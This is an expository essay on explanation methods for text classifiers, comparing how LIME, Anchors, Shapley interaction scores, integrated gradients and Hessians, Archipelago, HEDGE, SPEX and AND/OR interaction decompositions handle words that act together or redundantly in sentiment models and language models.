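Lopardo and colleagues prove that an anchor cannot contain a word the classifier ignores in an idealized version of Anchors, which checks every set of words and chooses the most precise of the shortest ones. The standard program skips that last step. They ran it 100 times on a classifier that ignored the word "indie", and four of the ten most frequent anchors contained that word.

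### "Good" hides "not bad"

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) applied LIME and Anchors to several hand-written rules. Under one rule, a review is positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave each a positive score, with the highest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", the same explanation it gave for a rule based only on the presence of "good".

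If each word occurs once, the precision values explain the result:

| Set | Precision | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| {"good"} | 1 | 1 |
| {"not", "bad"} | 1 | 2 |
| {"not"} or {"bad"} | 0.75 | 1 |
| any word outside the rule | 0.625 | 1 |

The set {"not", "bad"} is precise enough, but {"good"} is shorter. Lopardo and Garreau had expected LIME and Anchors to highlight the same words, since "not", "bad" and "good" all seem important for the decision.

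Anchors can be defended here because it does what Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to do. An anchor is a sufficient condition, and "good" is one. This doesn't rule out other sufficient sets, so leaving out a second one is not an error. The anchor also shows that "good" is enough by itself. With the default weights, the formula for LIME's scores gives about 0.20 for "not", 0.20 for "bad" and 0.57 for "good". These scores don't show that "good" is enough by itself or that "not" and "bad" work only as a pair.

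In their own experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new examples more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. This is good evidence that a sufficient condition can help readers, but it doesn't show them what would change the label. Deleting "good" from this review leaves it positive, which someone who saw only the anchor would not expect.

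### A fifth "very"

The next rule classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When "very" occurs four times and "good" once, Anchors returns {"very", "good"}. With a fifth "very", it usually returns only {"good"}. Lopardo and Garreau consider this surprising and undesirable, particularly because the user doesn't control how many occurrences of "very" it takes for the word to be dropped.

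This happens because Anchors masks each occurrence of a word separately. The set {"good"} fails only if every "very" is masked. With four occurrences of "very", the probability of this is 1/16, so the precision is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, just below the threshold of 0.95. With five or more, the precision is at least 1 − 1/32 ≈ 0.969, so {"good"} qualifies, and it is shorter than {"very", "good"}.

For Anchors, therefore, the rule becomes "at least one of the five occurrences of 'very', and 'good'", in which the repetitions form an OR. Anchors misses "very" because its occurrences are redundant, as the leave-one-out test does. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the rule remains an AND of two words and the scores don't depend on the number of repetitions.

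Lopardo and colleagues prove a general version for rules that require several words. Omitting a required word that occurs m times multiplies the anchor's precision by 1 − 1/2^m. If two required words occur five times each, omitting both gives a precision of 0.969² ≈ 0.94, so Anchors can drop one of them but not both. The anchor keeps required words that occur rarely.

The word "good" is not sufficient for a positive label under the classifier's rule, because the classifier labels "The food is good" negative. The defence that an anchor is only a sufficient condition therefore doesn't work well here. The precision of 0.969 is correct for random copies of this one review, almost all of which still contain a "very". But Ribeiro and colleagues recommend anchors because readers can apply them to new texts, and a reader who applied {"good"} to other reviews would often be wrong.

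Masking occurrences separately is still appropriate for some classifiers. For example, a classifier that rates only taste should treat the two occurrences of "amazing" differently in "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing". LIME's standard procedure for text can't show this difference because it gives both occurrences a single score. That procedure is better for a rule that only checks whether a word is present.

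Repetition has a similar effect when two pairs of words are alternatives. Lopardo and Garreau's example is "('not' and 'bad') or ('very' and 'good')". (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the two conditions, which would make the rule an AND, but the figure uses OR.) If each word occurs once, both pairs have a precision of 1 and the same length, so Anchors can return either. If "very" occurs often enough, "good" alone is enough. It fails only if every "very" is masked and "not" or "bad" is masked too. With four occurrences of "very", {"good"} has a precision of 1 − (1/16 × 3/4) = 0.953, which is above the threshold. Without the "not" and "bad" pair, it would take five occurrences to cross the threshold.

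LIME gives all four words the same score, about 0.3, however often they occur, so the reader sees every word in the rule but can't tell which words pair up. An anchor with two words shows one pair, but the reader can't tell from it that there is another.

### Agreement with a ranking of the words

Lopardo and Garreau also compared the methods on three collections of reviews, using logistic models. Such a model adds up a contribution from each word, so its words have a known order of importance. For each review, the researchers took the N most important words according to the model, where N is the number of words in the anchor. They compared this set with the anchor and, separately, with LIME's N highest-scoring words. For each comparison, they divided the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Their agreement index is the average of this ratio, and 1 means that the sets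 always match.

| Reviews | LIME's agreement | Anchors' agreement | LIME's average time | Anchors' average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 s | 0.19 s |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 s | 3.83 s |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 s | 33.87 s |

Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME is better at identifying the most important words. This is fair as a conclusion about rankings, but it isn't evidence that the anchors are wrong because, as they note, a minimal sufficient set doesn't have to consist of the most important words. If any one of four words is enough for the label, each is a correct anchor, but only the one with the largest contribution agrees with the ranking. An anchor that names one of the other three scores 0, the same as one that names an irrelevant word.

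Further results from Lopardo and colleagues suggest that redundancy accounts for much of the disagreement. They separately calculated a similar index, which ranks words by their weight in the model without counting repetitions, for reviews that were harder for the model to classify.

| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
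| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When a model is very confident, its label changes only if many words are masked, so many short sets of words qualify as anchors, and the program picks among them more or less at random. When the model is less confident, fewer sets are precise enough, and these tend to contain the words with the largest weights. The low agreement on Yelp therefore seems to come mostly from easy reviews with many possible anchors. On IMDB, agreement remains fairly low even for the harder reviews.

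## Scores for pairs of words in sentiment classifiers

A list of single-word scores can't reliably show whether a label needs both of two words or only one of them, but a score for the pair can. The pairwise interaction score is the joint effect of two words minus their separate effects. With the other words masked, it works out as

v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

Under OR the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second word adds nothing once the first is visible. Under AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither word has an effect alone. If each word adds one half regardless of the other, the score is 0. When both words raise the output, a negative score means they overlap and a positive score means they reinforce each other.

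The pair's score depends on which output we explain, as in the simpler tests. In the logistic classifier where two words each add 4 logits, the pair's score for the probability is −0.64 with a bias of −2 and 0.64 with a bias of −6. Its score for the logit is 0 in both cases.

### Averaging over the rest of the text

In a longer text, some of the other words may be visible too. If S is the set of those words, the score becomes

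Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δ(S) over all subsets S of the other words. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) apply it to sentiment classifiers in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. For a text of n words, the weight of each subset S is |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. This is the probability that exactly the words in S appear before A and B when the pair is treated as one unit and the n − 1 units are revealed in random order.

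Suppose that k words matter. Under AND, Δ(S) is 1 if S contains all of the other k − 2 words, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 1 only when the pair appears last among k − 1 units, which happens with probability 1/(k − 1). Under OR, Δ(S) is −1 if S contains none of the other k − 2 words. If S contains any of them, the output is 1 even without the pair, and Δ(S) is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Δ(S) is therefore −1 only when the pair appears first, which has the same probability. Each pair's index is +1/(k − 1) under AND and −1/(k − 1) under OR.

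The Shapley value of a single word stays the same when we exchange "kept" and "removed", but the interaction index changes sign. It can therefore separate mixed rules that have identical Shapley values, such as these two:

| Pair | ("not" and "good") or "terrible" | ("not" or "good") and "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | +½ | −½ |
| "not", "terrible" | −½ | +½ |
| "good", "terrible" | −½ | +½ |

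The index also shows how words interact in the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which the Shapley values of the single words do not. The hand-written film classifier returns 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". "Very" and "good" get +0.25, so they reinforce each other. "Nice" and "good" get −0.65 because each makes the other largely redundant. "Nice" and "very" get −0.05.

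However, an average can hide interactions that change sign. Suppose a classifier labels a text positive when at least two of three words of praise are visible. If the third word is masked, the other two form an AND and Δ is 1, but if it is visible, either of the others is enough and Δ is −1. The index is therefore 0 for every pair, as it would be if each word added 1/3 to the output.

### Where gradients go flat

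Gradients can measure a word's effect without masking it. We give each word a value from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully present). The gradient for a word is the rate at which the output changes when we change that word's value slightly and keep the others fixed.

The gradient at the full text misses an OR for the same reason the leave-one-out test does. In the logistic classifier with a bias of −2, where the words behave like an OR, the gradient for each word is only 0.01 because the output is saturated when both words are visible. With a bias of −6, where the words behave like an AND, the gradient is 0.42.

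Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a blank text to the real one. If x is the real input, x′ the blank one and f the model's output, the score of word i is

φ(i) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integration path passes through the steep part of the curve, so both words get credit even if the output is flat at the end. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the logistic example, each word gets 0.44 whether the bias is −2 or −6. Integrated gradients therefore gives credit to both words in an OR, but like the Shapley value, it can't distinguish them from the words in an AND.

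Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give an even clearer example, a network that returns a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Its output is the same with both features on as with both off. Integrated gradients also gives each feature the same score in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether two strong effects cancelled or both features were absent.

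Their solution, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. A word's score is itself a function of the input, so the second application measures how much word j contributes to the score of word i:

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

AND can be written as the smooth function x_A x_B, and OR as x_A + x_B − x_A x_B. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½ under both rules. Integrated Hessians gives the pair an interaction score of +¼ under AND and −¼ under OR. Subtracting the interaction from each word's score leaves ¼ under AND and ¾ under OR.

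The method needs second derivatives, which are zero in networks built from ReLU units (these output the larger of 0 and their input). Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation without retraining the network.

### One negative adjective after another

Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the SST film reviews. They tested it on a phrase with an increasing number of negative adjectives.

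| Text | Confidence that it is negative |
|---|---|
| a bad movie | 0.9981 |
| a bad, terrible movie | 0.9983 |
| a bad, terrible, awful movie | 0.9984 |
| a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie | 0.9984 |

The confidence hardly changed as the list of adjectives got longer, so a fixed total attribution was divided among more adjectives. The adjectives' interactions with one another were positive and grew with the length of the list, while each adjective's interaction with "movie" was negative.

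The overlap has a positive score here because the output measures positive sentiment, which the adjectives lower. Suppose the output is 1 for a positive review, and either "boring" or "disappointing" lowers it to 0. The pair's score is then 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, although the rule for a negative label is an OR. If the output falls only when both words are visible, the score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For words that lower the output, a positive score therefore means overlap and a negative one means reinforcement. We can avoid the confusion by always explaining the output for the predicted label, because words that favour that label raise its output.

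The sign of an interaction doesn't always show whether two words each suffice or must occur together. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, as it was between "bad" and "terrible". But "not" reverses the effect of "bad", while "terrible" duplicates it. Telling the two cases apart requires the model's output for both words together, which stays negative for "bad, terrible" and becomes positive for "not bad". A simpler convolutional network classified the same sentence as negative, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

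The adjective example is good evidence of saturation. The increase from 0.9981 to 0.9984 raises the log-odds by only about 0.2, from 6.3, so the flattening doesn't come just from converting logits to probabilities. The example is weaker evidence that any one of the four adjectives is enough. "Bad" was in every sentence, so we don't know how DistilBERT would classify sentences with only the other three, or "a movie" with no adjective at all.

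Janizek and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known interactions. When the interactions were products of two numbers, the scores for individual examples had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true values. When they were maxima and minima, which are graded forms of OR and AND, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the Shapley interaction index. This test may be too strict, since it seems to count the whole maximum as an interaction, including the part that each number would contribute separately.

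### Archipelago: the full text and the blank text

Integrated Hessians requires access to the inside of a network, and the exact Shapley interaction index requires every subset of words. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, propose a method called Archipelago that needs only the model's outputs. It computes Δ for each pair in just two contexts, one with all the other words visible and one with all of them masked. This is what Δ comes to for a pair of words in each rule:

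| Rule | Other words masked | Other words visible |
|---|---|---|
| OR of two words | −1 | −1 |
| AND of two words | 1 | 1 |
| OR of three or more | −1 | 0 |
| AND of three or more | 0 | 1 |

Either context is enough for rules of two words. For longer rules, a pair in an OR scores 0 in the visible context because another sufficient word is always present, while a pair in an AND scores 0 in the masked context because the other required words are missing. A method that uses only one context would therefore miss one of these longer rules completely.

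Archipelago squares both values and averages them, so a pair scores 1 in a two-word rule and ½ in a longer one. Squaring keeps the values from cancelling out. For example, when a classifier needs any two of three words, each pair scores 1 with Archipelago but 0 on the Shapley interaction index. But squaring also removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the words overlap or reinforce each other. Anyone who kept the two values separate and unsquared could identify the rule from the table.

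Measuring Δ in both contexts still misses some rules. If a classifier needs any three of five words of praise, Δ for two of them is 0 when the other three are masked, because two words aren't enough, and also 0 when the other three are visible, because those three are already enough. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions are unlikely to depend on a particular mixture of visible and masked words, since a masked word has no meaning. This assumption is reasonable for idioms, but less so for a classifier that in effect counts words of praise.

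To test the choice of contexts, they removed the masked one and compared the results on a few sentences and images. The interactions tended to involve more telling words when the masked context was included. They show this comparison only in pictures, so it is weak evidence. A second experiment, on the SST reviews, is more convincing. Adding the masked context to the visible one changed the list of strongest pairs much more than adding a second random context to a first. Adding a third context then changed little. The two extreme contexts seem to reveal different interactions, as expected from the table.

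Tsang and colleagues also built functions of 40 features, some with ANDs of 20 features each. In one function, they replaced an AND with a condition that holds only while all 20 features are masked. Revealing any one of them breaks the condition, so it is an OR with the output reversed. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above all the non-interacting pairs, while estimates of the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance. The exact index would also have ranked the pairs correctly, so the estimates probably failed because they used too few samples. The functions also favour Archipelago, because Tsang and colleagues designed them to suit its two contexts.

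### Which words interact, and in which direction they push

Archipelago uses a separate score for the direction of an effect. Tsang and colleagues object that a positive interaction between "bad" and "awful" looks like praise to a reader. They therefore use pair scores only to find interacting words, then score the whole set with a keep-only test, v(set) − v(∅). This score is negative for "bad" and "awful", as expected.

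The correlation between the scores for phrases and the sentiment that people had assigned to them was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The low correlations show that interaction scores are poor measures of sentiment, but not that they are poor measures of interaction, since the score for two insults that overlap should have a different sign from the score for two that reinforce each other.

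Archipelago's final output, however, distinguishes the rules no better than single-word scores do. The method merges interacting pairs that share a word, so a three-word OR and a three-word AND each become one set of three words with a score of 1. The rule ("not" and "good") or "terrible" gives the same result, because all three of its pairs interact.

### Phrases and distant words

Hierarchical explanations show how words combine into phrases and phrases into the whole text. HEDGE, a method by Chen and colleagues, builds these explanations from the top down. It splits the text where the two parts interact least, then splits the resulting pieces the same way until only single words are left. Each piece's score is the model's output for the predicted label on that piece alone, minus the highest output for any other label.

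HEDGE splits a text where the signed score is lowest, so it treats words that each suffice differently from words that must occur together. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", a split between the adjectives scores −1 and a split anywhere before "boring" scores 0, so HEDGE separates the two sufficient words first. In "sit down and take it easy", a split inside "take it easy" scores 1, so the phrase stays whole until the surrounding words have been split off. If HEDGE used absolute values, it would keep the words together in both cases.

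To save computation, HEDGE assumes that words and phrases interact most strongly with their neighbours. It calculates the interaction between two pieces of text from those pieces and a few adjacent ones, and masks everything else. Each piece is a continuous stretch of text. In the experiments, HEDGE identified "not a bad" as an important phrase for BERT, which correctly rated a review positive. An LSTM did not capture the combination and rated the same review negative.

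Chen and colleagues tested whether the most important phrase in each text depends on its words staying together. They moved the phrase's words to random positions in the text and measured how much the probability of the label fell. It fell by an average of 0.10 to 0.12 for BERT and by 0.05 or less for the LSTM and a convolutional network. This suggests that BERT makes more use of phrases. But the test measures sensitivity to word order, so it would not detect an AND that only requires the words to be present somewhere in the text.

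The assumption about neighbours works well for idioms and negations. It works less well for classifiers that need two words from different sentences, and probably for most ORs, since writers tend to spread words of praise across a review. HEDGE may detect that two halves of a review overlap, but it can't group "nice" in the first sentence with "good" in the last without including all the words between them.

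In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drop this restriction. Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. In one film review, it joined "courage" with "is inspiring", although there were other words between them. In a pair of sentences where the first implied the second, it joined "has a" in one with "available" in the other.

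The method measures interaction by how much one group's score changes when the other group is missing, and it can use scores from LIME or the leave-one-out test. With the leave-one-out test, the change in A's score when we delete B is

[v(N) − v(N∖{A})] − [v(N∖{B}) − v(N∖{A, B})]

This is Δ with all the other words visible. The method adds the absolute values for both directions, so the result is twice the size of Δ and has no sign. Because the other words are visible, the score can also miss interactions. In an OR of three words, every pair starts with a score of 0. The method can detect the interaction of two of these words with the third only if those two happen to merge.

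Ju and colleagues compared the methods by deleting or masking the highest-scoring 10% and 20% of words and measuring the fall in the label's probability. Across two data sets, the average fall was 52.5 percentage points for the leave-one-out test and 63.6 for the hierarchy built from it. It was 62.5 for LIME, 68.5 for the hierarchy built from LIME, and 54.7 for HEDGE. A version of the leave-one-out hierarchy that could merge only adjacent groups, but was otherwise identical, did worse on both data sets, which is the most direct evidence against that restriction. Ju and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this kind of test favours explanations that are themselves based on removing words.

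### Reviews of several hundred words

Testing pairs takes much more computation as texts get longer. For p words, Archipelago needs p² + p + 2 classifier outputs, which is 422 for a sentence of 20 words and 90,302 for a review of 300. Testing larger groups takes even more computation, since 300 words form about 4.5 million groups of three.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set T of words:

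v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

Each term changes sign whenever one more word of T becomes visible. For a rule of two words, the single-word terms are −¼ under both OR and AND, but the term for the pair is −¼ under OR and +¼ under AND. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. This lets it find the large terms without checking all 2^n sets.

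SPEX can handle about 1,000 words or other inputs. It needs roughly 20,000 model outputs for 100 inputs and, because the number grows with the logarithm of the length, only about 30,000 for 1,000 inputs. Archipelago would need 10,102 outputs for 100 inputs and just over a million for 1,000, and would cover only pairs. On long texts, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for randomly masked copies up to 20% more accurately than single-word methods did. In "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified them as a pair.

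For a large language model, 20,000 calls to explain one answer is still a lot. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold. They noticed that when a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller were also among the largest terms. Collections of decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX works in three steps:

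1. Mask random sets of words and record the model's outputs.
2. Train decision trees to predict those outputs.
3. Calculate the terms from the trees, which takes no further calls to the model.

Butler and colleagues used about 4,000 to 37,000 masked copies of each film review, depending on the accuracy they wanted and the review's length, which ranged from 256 to 512 words. Pure ORs and ANDs fit the assumption well, because every group inside them has a term of the same size. The trees did worse in simulations with large groups whose smaller parts had no terms.

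Long ORs are harder for such methods because random masks hide only about half the words. If any one of ten words of praise is enough, all ten are missing from only one copy in 1,024, or about four in 4,000. The average of Δ over all masks is then −1/256 for each pair, compared with −1/9 for the Shapley interaction index. With a yes-or-no output, the most redundant reviews could therefore appear to have almost no interactions.

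*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also uses decision trees, but adds a correction for the trees' errors. It reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods, including in applications with thousands of features.

Even accurate estimates can be hard to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to describe a model's behaviour on one film review, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand is slow. Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting the terms into ANDs and ORs of words, which are closer to rules a person could state.

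## Splitting a model's output into AND terms and OR terms

The sign of a pairwise interaction score depends both on whether the words overlap or reinforce each other and on whether they raise or lower the output. Li and Zhang, who gave the "boring and disappointing" and "take it easy" examples, separate these two factors by using one kind of term for words that reinforce each other and another for words that overlap. An AND term adds its value to the output only when all of its words are visible, while an OR term adds its value when at least one is. Their 2023 note summarizes a technique from a study of a neural network that plays Go, but it works for any model whose inputs we can mask.

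### Two sets of terms

For a set of words S, the AND term is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S, including S itself and the empty set. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's work of 1963. It is what remains of v(S) after we subtract the AND terms of all smaller subsets. For a single word it is v({A}) − v(∅), the result of the keep-only test. For two words it is the pairwise interaction score with all the other words masked. (The 2023 note prints v(S) instead of v(L) inside the sum, which would make every term 0 except the one for the empty set. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the correct formula.)

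The OR term for a non-empty set S is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L)

and I_or(∅) is v(∅). This is the same kind of sum, but it masks the words in L instead of keeping them. For a single word it is v(N) − v(N∖{A}), the result of the leave-one-out test. For two words it is the pairwise score with all the other words visible, with its sign reversed.

Li and Zhang call a set of terms faithful if it reproduces the model's output on all 2^n masked versions of the text. If T is the set of visible words, this means:

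- With AND terms only, v(T) is the sum of I_and(S) over every set S contained in T.
- With OR terms only, v(T) is v(∅) plus the sum of I_or(S) over every set S that shares at least one word with T.

Only one set of AND terms meets the first condition, and only one set of OR terms meets the second. The terms for the two-word rules, with outputs of 0 and 1, are as follows.

| Term | OR rule in AND terms | OR rule in OR terms | AND rule in AND terms | AND rule in OR terms |
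|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each rule takes one term of its own type and three of the other. When we write the OR rule in AND terms, each word gets 1 for being enough by itself. The pair gets −1, because otherwise a text with both words would score 2 instead of 1.

The sign of a term now shows only the direction of the effect. For example, if either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to lower the score of a positive review from 1 to 0, the OR vocabulary represents this with a constant of 1 and a single term of −1 for the two words.

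### Thirty-one terms or one

The difference between the vocabularies grows quickly with the number of words. An OR of k words is always a single OR term, but in AND terms it needs one term for every non-empty subset, or 2^k − 1 in all. The terms are 1 for subsets with an odd number of words and −1 for those with an even number. For five words, that makes 31 terms:

| Number of words in the subset | Number of subsets | AND term for each |
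|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

With all five words visible, the sum is 5 − 10 + 10 − 5 + 1 = 1, as it should be. For ten words there are 1,023 terms.

Conversely, an AND of five words can be written as one AND term or as 31 OR terms with the same alternating signs. This is because the OR terms of v are the AND terms of its dual, v(N) − v(N∖S). Equivalently, as Chen and colleagues put it, an OR term is an AND term, apart from its sign, if we treat masked words as present and visible words as absent.

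Someone who looked only at AND terms might therefore conclude that a five-word OR was a complicated set of 31 interactions, many of which cancel. Shapley values don't show this complexity, because they divide each AND term equally among its words, and each word's total comes to 1/5.

Both descriptions are exact for any model. A text of n words has 2^n masked versions and 2^n AND terms, so the AND terms can reproduce any list of outputs, even random numbers, and so can the OR terms. Exact reproduction is therefore not evidence that a model uses ANDs or ORs, but how few terms it takes can be informative.

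### Looking for the shortest mixture

Li and Zhang believe that the output of a real network mixes both kinds of interaction. They therefore divide it into two parts,

v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S)

and compute AND terms from the first part and OR terms from the second. The division can be different for every masked version of the text:

- v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p(S)
- v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p(S)

The terms add up to the right output whatever values we choose for the numbers p(S). Li and Zhang choose the values that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, known as the lasso, because it tends to make most terms zero or almost zero.

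For a two-word OR, the search might start with every p(S) at 0. This splits the output equally between AND terms of ½, ½ and −½ and an OR term of ½, and the absolute values of these four terms add up to 2. The total is lowest, at 1, when the whole output goes to the OR part.

The hand-written film classifier shows why a mixture can be useful. It returns 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". The following are three exact descriptions of its scores for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good".

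| Description | Terms | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | "nice" 0.7; "good" 0.6; "nice" and "good" −0.6; "very" and "good" 0.3; all three −0.1 | 2.3 |
| OR terms only | "very" 0.2; "good" 0.2; "nice" or "very" 0.1; "nice" or "good" 0.7; "very" or "good" −0.2; any of the three −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Mixture | "nice" 0.1; "nice" or "good" 0.6; "very" and "good" 0.3; all three −0.1 | 1.1 |

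No other combination of terms has a total below 1.1, and the mixture is also the easiest to read. Having "nice", "good" or both adds 0.6, "nice" adds another 0.1, and "very" adds 0.3 to "good". The last term accounts for "very" adding only 0.2 when "nice" has raised the score to 0.7.

For real networks, Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each output, because reproducing the outputs exactly would take many tiny terms. They suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), and Chen and colleagues use 2%. The allowance matters most for large sets of words, because their terms combine many outputs. Chen and colleagues show that if each output has independent random noise of variance σ², the term for a set S has variance 2^|S| σ². Its standard deviation is 2σ for a pair of words and 32σ for ten words.

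The method needs the model's output on every masked version of a text, so researchers usually vary only about ten words. Ten words require 1,024 runs of the model and produce 2,048 possible terms. Chen and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per sentence to analyse two versions of BERT on the SST film reviews.

### When two descriptions are equally short

The shortest description isn't always unique. Suppose two words each add ½ to the output, regardless of the other. One description has a term of ½ for each word. Another has an AND term of ½ and an OR term of ½ for the pair. They give the same outputs, because with one word visible only the OR term counts, and with both visible the AND and OR terms add up to 1. Both descriptions have two terms that sum to 1, so the fit could produce the second and report an AND and an OR between words that don't interact.

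The rule ("not" and "good") or "terrible" also has two shortest descriptions, each with a total of 3:

- In AND terms, "terrible" gets 1, "not" and "good" get 1 as a pair, and all three words get −1.
- In OR terms, "not" or "terrible" gets 1, "good" or "terrible" gets 1, and any of the three gets −1.

The first is close to how a person would state the rule. The second is just as accurate, but few readers would recognize "not good" in it.

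Ties like these may help explain a result that Chen and colleagues report for BERT. They fitted the terms to the same model and SST sentences twice, from different random starting values, and compared the 100 largest terms of each kind.

| Model | Overlap of AND terms | Overlap of OR terms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

These overlaps are very low. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so two random selections of 100 would overlap by about 10%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to local minima, solutions that no small change can improve. But the total being minimized is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so all its local minima are equally low. The two fits must therefore have reached different solutions with the same total or stopped too early. Li and Zhang usually start from zero, which makes the result repeatable, but other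 solutions may be just as short.

To make the choice less arbitrary, Chen and colleagues fit several models together. For each set of words, the main penalty applies only to the largest term among the models, so including that term in the other models adds little to the penalty. In one example sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 largest terms with this method, compared with 16 with separate fits. They argue that shared terms are more trustworthy, because a pattern found in only one model may come from overfitting. But the method favors shared terms, so the larger overlap is only partly evidence about the models.

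Chen and colleagues cite Occam's razor to justify preferring few terms. This preference matters little in a pure case. If "boring" and "disappointing" each produce the negative label on their own, the keep-only test shows it whichever terms we use. But when the output is graded or the rule is mixed, we can't say how much of the output comes from an OR without preferring some descriptions to others. If two words each add ½, the OR term could be anything from 0 to ½. The size of the OR interaction we attribute to a model therefore depends partly on which description we find simplest.

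### How few terms a language model needs

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested whether short descriptions exist for real models. They studied language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and networks that classify images and three-dimensional shapes. They gave the language models 100 sentences on subjects such as public health and monetary policy. They chose ten meaningful words or phrases in each and masked them by replacing their embeddings with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. They used the log-odds of the next token as the model's output.

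Of the 2,048 possible terms, an average of 10 to 79 had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The researchers used the 100 largest terms plus a constant to predict the output for every masked version of the input. These predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the output (R² = 0.997).

This is good evidence that short descriptions exist, because 100 terms can't reproduce 1,024 arbitrary outputs so closely. Other sets of terms might work too. It would also help to know how closely the ten single-word terms reproduce the outputs by themselves, since log-odds are often nearly additive.

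Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of noticeable terms. The limit is low if the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more words become visible, and if positive and negative terms don't cancel too much. They argue that well-trained networks normally meet these conditions. A classifier that counts words might not. If it labels a review positive when at least five of ten words of praise are visible, the average output jumps from 0 to 1 at the fifth word. Describing this rule exactly takes 638 AND terms or 386 OR terms, although a mixture of the two might need fewer. If the output is instead a log-odds score that rises by the same amount with each word, ten terms are enough.

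### Terms that different models share

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares the terms of 16 models, from BERT-large to recent models with up to about 14 billion parameters, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the researchers chose a next token that both considered likely. They varied ten randomly selected meaningful words by masking them with a fixed embedding. The fit allowed an error of 1% of the difference between the outputs on the full input and the fully masked input.

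One OR term was −0.53 for "fly" and "airspace" when the next token was "rules". Either word made "rules" less likely, and adding the other had no further effect through this term.

A prompt typically had 50 to 150 noticeable terms. A term counted as shared if it was noticeable in both models and had the same sign in both. Between 2 and 22 terms per prompt were shared, compared with 58 to 78 that were not. The shared terms tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words.

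For pairs of the more advanced models, the shared terms accounted for 61% to 77% of the output. This calculation adds up the shared and unshared terms separately, so positive and negative terms can cancel within each sum. For example, if the shared terms add up to 2 and the unshared terms are 5 and −4, the shared part is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, even though the unshared terms are much larger in absolute size.

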